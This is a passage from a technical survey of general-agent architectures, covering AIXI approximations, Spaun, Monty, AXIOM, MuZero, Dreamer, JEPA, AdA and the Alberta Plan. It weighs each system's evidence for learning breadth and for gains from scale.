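Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one possible environment at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. In the example, the agent would pick the ordinary mixture about 9% of the time and soon learn that acting is safe. But if the punishment were real, the same experiment would ruin the agent. No agent can learn safely about every environment when some mistakes are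 permanent.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that also explores at random. Like Q-learning, it predicts the total reward that will follow each action rather than modelling the environment, but it uses a mixture of predictors over the whole history. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, which cannot be guaranteed for AIXI. The proof requires the mixture to include the right predictor for AIQI's own behaviour, which is hard to ensure because that behaviour depends on the predictors. They also tested a computable approximation of AIQI.

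### Training neural networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction with neural networks. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. In principle, a large enough network trained perfectly on enough of this data would converge to Solomonoff induction.

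Larger networks predicted better. In a separate experiment, the largest networks matched CTW on data for which CTW is the best possible predictor. Networks trained on random programs did better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gained only a little accuracy from this training. They also failed on sequences four times longer than those in training. Random programs rarely resemble anything people care about. The networks also only predicted data, so the experiments tested the prediction half of AIXI and not the planning half.

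In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much prediction error can increase when a predictor falls slightly short of the ideal. Let *η* be the extra prediction loss, in bits, over a whole sequence, averaged over all environments by weight. The extra squared error, averaged the same way, is at most proportional to *η*. But in a single environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long, it can be proportional to *η* × 2^*K*.

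A good average score does not guarantee good results in rare environments, even when the ideal predictor would handle all of them. For example, a predictor could copy the ideal one except after an opening sequence with probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. After that opening, it could guess by tossing a coin for more than 10 million steps and add at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. A test on typical data would almost never reveal this, but the predictor would be useless for millions of steps in an environment that always starts with that opening. Li and Teng show that such predictors can exist, though training need not produce one.

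*From AGI to ASI* (2026) regards current approximations of AIXI as impractical, but takes them as a sign that the Legg-Hutter score can rise steadily with more computing power and data. That may be true of average performance, but for rare tasks, Li and Teng's result favours adding more examples of the important ones to the training data, so someone must know in advance which tasks those are.

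## Architectures modelled on the brain: Spaun, Thousand Brains and active inference

No computer can fully implement AIXI, whereas human brains already learn a wide range of tasks with limited time and energy. The brain is therefore an obvious model for AI, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts that AGI will come from brain-like algorithms. Researchers disagree about what to copy from the brain. Spaun reproduces neurons and brain regions, while Monty reproduces a circuit that repeats across the cortex. AXIOM uses only a mathematical theory of what brains do and contains no neurons.

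### One network, eight tasks

Spaun is a simulation of 2.5 million neurons that communicate in brief pulses. Its input is a series of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters, and it answers by drawing with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia. Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, tested it on eight tasks:

- copying a digit in the original handwriting
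- recognising a digit and writing it in Spaun's own style
- learning which of three choices pays best while the payoffs change
- repeating a list of digits
- counting on from a number
- answering questions about the positions of digits in a list
- working out a rule from examples such as 0 0 7 4 → 7 4, then applying it to 0 0 1 4
- completing a pattern such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?

The user selects a task by showing the letter A and a number, so A3 starts the list task. Spaun compresses each image into a smaller pattern of activity and maps that to a vector for a concept, such as TWO. To remember a list it must also store the order, which it would lose if it simply added the vectors together. It therefore binds each digit to a vector for its position before adding:

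$$\text{memory} = \text{FOUR}\otimes P_1 + \text{TWO}\otimes P_2 + \text{SEVEN}\otimes P_3$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which combines two vectors into one of the same length:

$$(a\otimes b)_i=\sum_j a_j\,b_{i-j}$$

The index wraps round at the ends. If *P*₂ were (0, 1, 0, 0), binding would shift every entry along by one place and turn (5, 1, 0, 2) into (2, 5, 1, 0). Shifting back would recover the original. Spaun's vectors are longer and less regular, so undoing the binding for position 2 gives roughly TWO, plus noise from the other digits. Spaun then picks the concept that best matches the result.

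In Spaun, a circuit modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help to select actions, controls where information flows. During the list task, the circuit sends each digit to memory, and when a question mark appears it connects memory to the arm. Spaun uses most of its components for several tasks, and it can do the tasks in any order without anyone adjusting it.

Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits that it had not trained on, compared with about 98% for people. It scored 88% on pattern completion after an adjustment to match the format of a human intelligence test, and people average 89% on that test's problems of this type. Like people, Spaun remembered the first and last digits of a list best, and 17 of 22 average human scores fell within the 95% confidence intervals from 40 simulated participants. Eliasmith reports that Spaun's timing is consistent with human behaviour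 and with recordings from single cells, using four time constants that were taken from measurements of neurotransmitters rather than fitted to the results.

These matches are good evidence that neurons could handle symbols in this way, but weaker evidence of generality. Kotseruba and Tsotsos singled out Spaun among simulated-neuron architectures for its range, but it cannot learn a completely new task. Its designers supplied the task codes, the procedures behind them and a set of concepts largely limited to the digits 0 to 9. They also calculated most of the connection strengths directly, and only the three-choice task changes any connections while Spaun runs. Spaun's range therefore shows reuse within a system that its designers had prepared for every task. According to a talk summary from the Foresight Institute, a later version has 6.3 million neurons and new functions, such as adapting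 to changes in the way its arm moves. It grew because its builders added functions, so its size is little evidence of whether a larger Spaun would learn more.

### From sequences to reference frames

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta to develop AI from a theory of the cortex. Numenta's earlier design, hierarchical temporal memory, learns sequences. It has several cells for each input, and the preceding inputs determine which ones fire, so the same note activates different cells in two melodies. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026) describes how an expected input activates only the cells that predicted it, while an unexpected one activates all the cells for that input, which brings back every context in which it could occur.

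The later Thousand Brains Theory adds movement and space. It proposes that each of the cortex's many similar columns learns complete models of objects, and that the columns reach agreement by voting. The first implementation is Monty, named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it on recognising objects in simulation.

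Each of Monty's learning modules receives data from one small patch of an object's surface. Software reduces the data to the patch's location, the direction it faces, its curvature and its colour. The module stores these features in a coordinate system fixed to the object, called a *reference frame*, so a mug's handle keeps the same coordinates when the mug turns.

To recognise an object, a module keeps many hypotheses, each consisting of an object, its rotation and the sensor's location on it. When the sensor moves by *v*, hypothesis *k* updates its location:

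$$x_k \leftarrow x_k + R_k^{-1}v$$

Here *R_k* is the rotation that the hypothesis assumes. Suppose the sensor is on a curved edge that could be the rim of a mug or a bowl, and then moves straight down. The mug hypothesis predicts an upright wall and the bowl hypothesis a sloping one. The hypothesis that matches what the sensor detects gains evidence, and the other loses it. Monty can also choose a movement that helps distinguish between hypotheses, such as going to where the handle should be if the object is a mug and not a soup can.

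When Monty has several modules, each sends its hypotheses to the others, shifted by the distance between their sensors. A module sensing the rim might support another's hypothesis that it is on the handle. Adding modules reduced the number of movements Monty needed, while accuracy stayed about the same. The final output is the object's name and rotation.

### Monty's accuracy, data and computation

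Monty learned 77 household objects from 14 angles each, with the correct name and rotation supplied every time.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned rotations with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations with noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

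The last row is good evidence that Monty relies mainly on shape. Monty also learned from little data. After one view of each object, it named about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer (a type of neural network for images) trained from scratch. Guessing would score 1.3%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images named objects about as well as Monty but was worse at judging their rotation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, Monty remembered the earlier ones, while the pretrained transformer largely forgot them.

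Leadholm and colleagues estimate that training the pretrained transformer took 528 million times as much computation as training Monty. This estimate attributes all the pretraining computation to learning 77 objects, although the network had also learned more than 21,000 other categories and could be reused for many tasks. The forgetting comparison also favours Monty, because Monty starts a separate model for each new object and has little to overwrite. The transformer trained only on the latest object, without the common remedy of mixing some old images with the new ones. Leadholm and colleagues point out, however, that an earlier reference-frame model resisted forgetting even with a fixed capacity.

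The computation Monty needs to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. If that continued, 77,000 objects would take a thousand times as much computation as 77. The team hopes to reduce the computation by merging models and sharing parts between them.

The tests used the same 77 objects as the training, so they measured recognition from new angles and included no new objects, such as an unfamiliar mug. Monty's designers had built in three-dimensional space and the geometry of rotation, which are exactly what this task needs. According to *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the plan behind Monty, learning modules should be able to model things "at any level of abstraction", and the theory extends reference frames to mathematics and society. The 2025 experiments did not test these abstract uses, moving objects, objects made of parts, or actions that change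 the world. Monty also lacks the sequence memory that Numenta began with. As *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out, Monty gets the same evidence from passing over a smooth area, a curve and an edge as from passing over them in reverse order.

### AXIOM and expected free energy

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception, learning and action as ways to keep surprise low. An observation is surprising if it has a low probability under the agent's model. Calculating surprise exactly usually takes too much computation, so the agent minimises an upper bound on it, called variational free energy.

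To choose actions, the agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, which is low when a plan should lead to preferred outcomes and teach the agent something. In AXIOM, an agent from the company VERSES, the preferred outcome is reward. Leaving out the discount for later steps, the formula for a plan *π* is

$$G(\pi)=-\sum_{\tau}\big(\text{expected reward}_\tau+\lambda\times\text{expected information gain}_\tau\big)$$

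where *τ* counts future steps and *λ* sets how much information is worth. AXIOM uses *λ* = 0.1. Suppose plan A has an expected reward of 3 and an information gain of 1, and plan B has 2.8 and 5. Then *G* is −3.1 for A and −3.3 for B, so the agent picks B. Once it has nothing left to learn from either plan, *G* is −3 for A and −2.8 for B, and it switches to A.

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model with four parts. The first groups the pixels of each video frame into objects by colour and position. The second sorts the objects into types, and the third collects simple patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts an object's next motion, and any reward, from its type and position, the agent's action and the nearest other object.

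Each part of AXIOM adds a new component when none of its existing ones explains what has just happened. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge similar components in the fourth part. For example, if it has lost points when a ball left the bottom of the screen in several places, it can merge the components for those events into one that also predicts a loss in the places in between. To act, it simulates 512 plans of 32 steps each and takes the first action of the best one.

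### Ten games and two baselines

The team built ten games with the help of a language model, including simplified versions of Pong and Breakout. They compared AXIOM with two deep RL programs that learn from pixels: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which has one. Each program played for 10,000 steps, and the table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
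|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM did best in six games, tied with one of the baselines in two, and lost to both in Cross and Drive. According to the paper's text, it matched or beat both baselines in every game, but the paper's figures contradict this. AXIOM led by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. In Hunt, BBF needed about 100,000 steps to reach the level AXIOM had reached in 10,000, while DreamerV3 was still playing almost at random.

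The last column shows AXIOM's scores without information gain, and this ablation suggests that the lead did not come from expected free energy. AXIOM scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Seeking information lowered scores because the agent repeated collisions to learn more about them. In Cross, where the agent has to cross a busy road, the higher score is misleading because the agent without information gain gave up after a few collisions, which limited its losses.

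Merging components mattered far more in some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen and has to apply what it learned in one place to another.

### When the test matches the assumptions

AXIOM used the same settings for all ten games, which is some evidence of learning breadth. But the same team designed the agent and the games. The games contain single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and only occasionally affect one another, and AXIOM assumes this kind of world. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM's assumptions as typical of arcade games.

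A correct assumption can replace a great deal of data. If a program assumes that a ball travels in a straight line at constant speed, two positions are enough to predict the rest of its path. A program that allows for any path needs many more examples, but it can also learn to predict a ball that swerves. AXIOM's quick learning shows that its assumptions suit these games and that it uses them well. It doesn't show how AXIOM would handle detailed images, objects that change shape, or a switch that opens a door on the other side of the screen. The switch would probably be hard, because AXIOM predicts interactions from the nearest object.

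A design with built-in assumptions can still be general. Heins and colleagues note that people also rely on basic expectations about objects, and MC-AIXI-CTW, which had almost none, was slow to learn even tic-tac-toe. A design's generality depends on how many tasks its assumptions fit. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft for later work. Researchers could test how much of AXIOM's lead remains on a new set of games designed by outsiders, and when the baselines receive the object positions that AXIOM extracts.

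Work from 2026 addresses harder problems but has not settled this question. *F3-AGI v4.0* (2026) reports an active inference agent that solved all 15 levels of the project's own five games, which were modelled on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, but were not the official ones. A version without one of the agent's main components also solved every level, though less efficiently, so the levels were too easy to show which design could solve more.

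Goria extended Monty to moving objects, using simulated boxes that look identical but have different weights hidden inside. After a few throws, the system could identify a box from its flight. In another experiment, it discovered for itself that boxes with the same surface were different objects. The boxes flew through a vacuum, and tracking software reported their movements. The system worked out how the weight was distributed in each box, but Goria had supplied the laws of motion.

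## Planning in a learned world model: MuZero, Dreamer and JEPA

AXIOM learned its games quickly because its designers built in the assumption that a world consists of coloured objects that move smoothly and collide. A more general agent would have to work out for itself what its world consists of. MuZero, Dreamer and the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) attempt this with neural networks that learn to compress each observation into a list of numbers and predict how actions will change that list. The evidence of learning breadth is much stronger for these systems than for the older designs, and the evidence of growth with scale is somewhat stronger.

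### Dyna: practice between real steps

Richard Sutton introduced the basic loop, called Dyna, in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent does three things:

1. It corrects its value estimates from the reward it received, much as Q-learning does.
2. It records in its world model what the action led to.
3. It picks *k* situations and actions, looks up what the model predicts for each, and corrects its value estimates as if those steps had really happened.

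In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the loop in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the exit. Without imagined steps, the agent learned only the last move before the exit on its first trip, and about one more move on each later trip. With 100 imagined steps per real step, it had good directions for much of the maze halfway through its second trip, and it generally found the shortest route by the fourth trip.

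Sutton then changed the maze to see what happens when the model becomes wrong. When he blocked the short route, two versions based on Q-learning found a longer one after about 800 steps, while the original version earned almost no further reward. When he opened a shortcut, only one version found it, because it had a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The others kept to the old route, so they never saw anything that contradicted their model. The bonus slightly reduced reward while the maze stayed the same.

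These agents stored everything in tables and could visit every square. Sutton regarded this as a limitation of the experiments, not of Dyna itself.

### MuZero: predicting only what the search needs

DeepMind's MuZero replaces the tables with neural networks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions:

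$$s^0=h(\text{observations})\qquad r^k,\,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)\qquad p^k,\,v^k=f(s^k)$$

The function *h* turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state *s*⁰. Given a hidden state and a possible action, *g* predicts the reward and the next hidden state. For any hidden state, *f* predicts a policy *p*, which indicates how promising each action is, and a value *v*. MuZero then chooses its move by tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. The policy directs the search to promising moves, and the value estimates what would happen beyond the point where a simulation stops.

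To train the networks, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, feeds in the next five actions and compares its predictions with three targets:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]$$

Each *ℓ* measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The target *u* is the reward that followed. The target *z* is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. The target *π* comes from the search. If 600 of 800 simulations tried move A first and 200 tried move B, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The policy network learns to predict which moves the search will try most, so the next search starts from a better guess.

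This loss does not require MuZero's hidden state to resemble a board or a screen. If clouds drift across the background of a game without affecting the score, the hidden state can omit them.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go and matched it at chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. It needed 20 billion frames per game, or over ten years of play at normal speed. A version that reused its past play more thoroughly reached a median of 731% with a hundredth of the data.

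An ablation on Ms. Pac-Man suggests that search was important for learning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training targets with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. After training, however, MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move, because its policy had already learned most of what search could add.

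### Dreamer: learning from imagined play

Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is closer to Dyna. It practices in its world model but acts directly from its policy, without looking ahead. The first version handled only continuous control, such as moving simulated limbs, and the second surpassed human scores on Atari. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third, DreamerV3.

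DreamerV3's world model encodes each observation as a compressed state *z* and carries a memory from step to step. It learns by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$$

*L*_pred measures the model's errors in reconstructing the observation, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues. The other two terms both measure the gap between the state the model expected and the state it encoded after seeing the observation. *L*_dyn trains the predictor to reduce this gap, and *L*_rep trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. The low weight on *L*_rep matters because an encoder could make its states perfectly predictable by removing all information from them.

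Practice then takes place entirely among compressed states. Dreamer's policy network is called the actor and its value network the critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for an imagined step as

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1})+\lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where *V* is the critic's estimate and *λ* sets how far to trust the imagined future over the critic. After the last step, *V* replaces the whole bracket. Suppose an agent in Minecraft imagines three steps towards its first piece of wood, with *γ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.5:

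| Imagined step | Predicted reward | Critic's value for the next state | Return *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to the tree | 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 2. Face the trunk | 0 | 0.4 | 1.44 |
| 3. Chop | 1 | 2.0 | 2.80 |

The calculation runs from the bottom up. Chopping is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Facing the trunk is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.44, and walking to the tree is worth 0.74. If the critic valued the starting state at 0.5, the rollout went better than expected. Without the agent having moved, training then makes the actor more likely to walk to the tree and raises the critic's estimate.

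DreamerV3 imagines only about 15 steps at a time and relies on the critic to estimate the rewards after that. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that errors build up over imagined steps and that a policy can learn to exploit them. If each predicted step has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 74% over 15 steps and only 13% over 100.

### More than 150 tasks, learned one at a time

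Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight benchmarks with more than 150 tasks, including Atari, three-dimensional mazes, robot control and Minecraft. They kept the same hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate. Normally, researchers moving from video games to robots have to spend considerable effort on retuning. One difficulty is that rewards differ in size by a factor of thousands from task to task, so DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with

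$$\text{symlog}(x)=\text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, which lets one learning rate suit both.

DreamerV3 beat PPO, a standard RL method that also ran with fixed settings, on every benchmark, and it matched or beat most of the specialised methods. In the three-dimensional mazes it outscored agents that had ten times as much experience. It did poorly on some tasks, such as the Atari game Skiing, where it scored −29,965, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for a human gamer. The fixed settings also did not cover every choice. The team used a smaller network for robot control and varied the amount of training per step of experience 32-fold between benchmarks.

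The hardest test was finding a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a player to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools. Extensive tuning was impractical, so the team used DreamerV3's default settings. All ten agents found at least one diamond during about 1,400 hours of play each, with no human play to copy, while the three baselines found none.

DreamerV3 can find a diamond, but not reliably. By the end of training, it got one in 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes, while experienced people need about 20 minutes. Its designers also made the task easier by rewarding it for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, listing everything it was carrying, letting it craft an item with a single action, and making blocks easier to break. ROCCA had more help in its diamond task, where "go to the key" was one action, but the 12 rewards still guided DreamerV3 through the steps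 to the diamond.

DreamerV3 started each task with an untrained network, so an agent that had learned Breakout could not use that knowledge in Pong. The experiments show that one learning procedure works on many kinds of task, which meets the definition of learning breadth, but they do not show that knowledge accumulates from one task to the next. Hafner and colleagues left a single world model for all the domains to future work. Such a procedure can also start slowly, as DreamerV3's low scores on several of AXIOM's games showed.

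### Dreamer 4 and recorded experience

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave Dreamer 4 the different problem of learning to find diamonds from recordings alone, without playing the real game until the test. Learning this way would be useful for robots, which can break things while they learn. The recordings were 2,541 hours of video from paid players, with every keypress and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy through imagined play.

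In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and got a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and language, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and found no diamonds. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode and learned from human play, but had to craft items with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. People also divided the job into tasks and specified their order for Dreamer 4.

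People could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4's world model, compared with five in the best earlier model. The model could also learn mostly from video without recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved at least 85% of the benefit of having them all, on two measures of image accuracy. In another test, the training videos included Minecraft's underworld, but the recorded actions came only from the ordinary world. The model still achieved at least 76% of the benefit in the underworld. If this holds for real video, such models could learn from the enormous amount of footage that has no recorded actions. However, Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

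### LeCun's blueprint

Yann LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a complete architecture around a world model. It has six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts future states.
- The *cost* module measures how undesirable a state is. One part is fixed and another, the critic, learns to anticipate future costs.
- *Short-term memory* stores past states and their costs.
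- The *actor* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules for each task.

According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module should be differentiable. The system can then calculate how a small change in any action or setting would affect the value of its cost function, and make changes that lower that value instead of trying alternatives at random.

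The main technical idea concerns the world model. Dreamer's training includes reconstructing whole images, so its model may spend effort on how each leaf on a tree moves. JEPA predicts only the *encoding* of what comes next:

$$\text{loss}=\big\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *E* is the encoder, *x* the current observation, *a* an action, *y* the next observation and *P* the predictor. The encoder can omit the leaves if they are unpredictable. An encoder that turned every image into the same numbers would have a loss of zero but be useless, a failure called collapse. One remedy is to require the encodings of different images to spread out evenly. MuZero also avoids reconstruction, but it needs rewards to learn what matters, whereas JEPA can learn from ordinary video.

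### What robots have tested

The main test of this idea on robots is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The team then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to take actions into account. To plan, the system receives a picture of the desired result and searches for actions that it predicts will lead to an encoding close to the picture's. It picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without training in either. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates images.

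Tasks with several stages are much harder for V-JEPA 2's robot model. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) compares planners on six tasks, with 20 trials each. All the planners started from that model, with 180 extra demonstrations and 360 practice episodes. The original planner succeeded in 24 of the 120 trials, even though it used its practice for Dyna-style learning. When a cup blocked a drawer, it succeeded in only three of 20 trials, probably because moving the cup aside does not immediately make the scene look more like the goal. The new planner also learns which intermediate goals the robot can reach. On the same task, it moved the cup first and opened the drawer in 12 trials, and it succeeded in 64 of 120 trials overall.

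*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes the same problem in a small JEPA trained on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted held-out episodes well and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but it could not reliably jump the first major obstacle to reach a distant one. An agent also needs a way to judge which intermediate states count as progress, which accurate prediction alone does not provide.

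Training a policy together with the model seems to help. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that this raised the success rate from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. The policy suggests sensible actions, so the planner spends less time on bad ones. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) applied JEPA to driving. Choosing among 8,192 possible paths, the system ended an average of 2.8 metres from goals 20 metres away. The goals were recordings of what the car would later see, which would not be available in real driving.

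These experiments test LeCun's perception module and world model, with search or a learned policy as the actor. In V-JEPA 2's robot tests, distance from a goal picture supplied by a person replaced the cost module. The tests had no configurator, the module that VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes as the key to handling many tasks with one architecture. The robot results therefore support JEPA as a way to build a world model, but they do not test the main claim to generality of LeCun's architecture.

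LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding and that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle found current models still brittle. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the company's hope that world models could eventually simulate cause and effect outside the physical world, for example to plan a product launch, but results on drawers, cups and cars are little evidence for that.

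### One network for many tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) addresses what DreamerV3 left out. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes one network trained on a vast number of automatically generated games in three-dimensional worlds. Each world has rules that the agent must discover, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can experiment in the first trial and apply what it found in later ones.

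AdA's weights stay fixed during the test, so all its learning on a new task happens in its memory, over a few trials instead of millions of steps. On held-out tasks, it improved from trial to trial about as quickly as people did. This is a stronger form of learning breadth than DreamerV3's, because one trained agent can handle tasks it was not trained on.

However, the same generator produced AdA's training and test tasks. A held-out task might combine objects and rules in a new way, but it still has the same kinds of objects, movements and goals. AdA has learned how to investigate these worlds, a skill that might be useless in Atari games or on a robot. It transfers a great deal of what it learns to new tasks, but its tasks are far less varied than those of DreamerV3, which learns each task from scratch.

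*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents trained across more varied collections of tasks: MR.Q, which does not plan with its model, and Newt, a world-model agent. MR.Q matched or beat Newt across Atari, simple physics games and three collections of simulated control and robot tasks. MR.Q still learns to predict what its actions will do, but only to encode its observations better. Similarly, an ablation of DreamerV3 found that its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning from rewards. A world model may therefore help mainly by forcing a network to learn a description of the world, rather than by letting the agent simulate the future.

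### Does more scale keep helping?

DreamerV3 has the clearest results on network size. Hafner and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger networks scored higher and needed less experience to reach a given score, and training more on each piece of experience reduced the amount needed further. This is the pattern expected of a method that improves with scale, but the test covered a 33-fold range of sizes on just two tasks, one in a three-dimensional maze and the other in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. On the 38 robot-control tasks, a network of 12 million parameters did as well as one of 200 million.

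Giving MuZero more time to search also had mixed results. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect model of the rules, even at ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari.

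Some of these tasks are too easy to show whether larger models perform better. If a small network already controls a simulated leg almost perfectly, a larger one has little room to improve. Minecraft leaves plenty of room for improvement, and Dreamer 4 is ten times the size of the DreamerV3 agents that played it. But Dreamer 4 also had different data, controls and time limits, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of size.

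AdA comes closest to combining breadth and growth, because its scores on held-out tasks rose with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. Researchers could try to extend that result beyond one family of worlds by training agents of several sizes on games, robots and mazes together, then measuring how quickly each size learns a kind of task missing from training. The MR.Q researchers took a step in this direction by continuing to train their agents on held-out environments.

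## Learning without end from experience: the Alberta Plan and OaK

Richard Sutton thinks a general agent should begin without knowledge of any particular domain and keep learning for as long as it runs, so that what it learns now helps it later. DreamerV3, by contrast, starts each task with an untrained network, and AdA's network stops changing once its training ends. The Alberta Plan, Sutton's research programme with colleagues at the University of Alberta, aims to build such a continually learning agent and leads to a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The group has tested several parts of OaK on small problems, but Sutton acknowledges that the full design cannot yet work at a large scale.

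### An agent without domain knowledge

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) limits the agent's data to its observations, actions and rewards. It gives low priority to special training sets and human help because these usually don't scale with computing power, a view Sutton calls the bitter lesson. The initial design should be simple, and the agent should become complex only because its world is complex. Sutton can imagine the core of such an agent fitting into about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

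If the agent learns or plans at all, it does so at every time step, with no separate training phase. Its four parts are perception, which summarises the past as a current state; one or more policies; value functions; and a world model. Perception, policies and value functions must keep pace with the world, while planning runs in the background, as in Dyna.

The plan has twelve steps. The first six rework the basic methods of RL so that they can run indefinitely. Steps 7 to 9 add planning and a first complete prototype, steps 10 and 11 build OaK, and step 12 uses such an agent to extend the abilities of a person or another agent. The researchers deliberately use toy problems, studying each issue in the simplest setting where it arises. In 2022 they expected the plan to cover five to ten years.

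Some designer's knowledge remains even so. Someone still has to choose the agent's sensors, its possible actions and, above all, what earns reward.

### The big world argument

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed justify constant learning with the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with both, Sutton points out that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex agents can't fully model each other, let alone everything else. So every agent must approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

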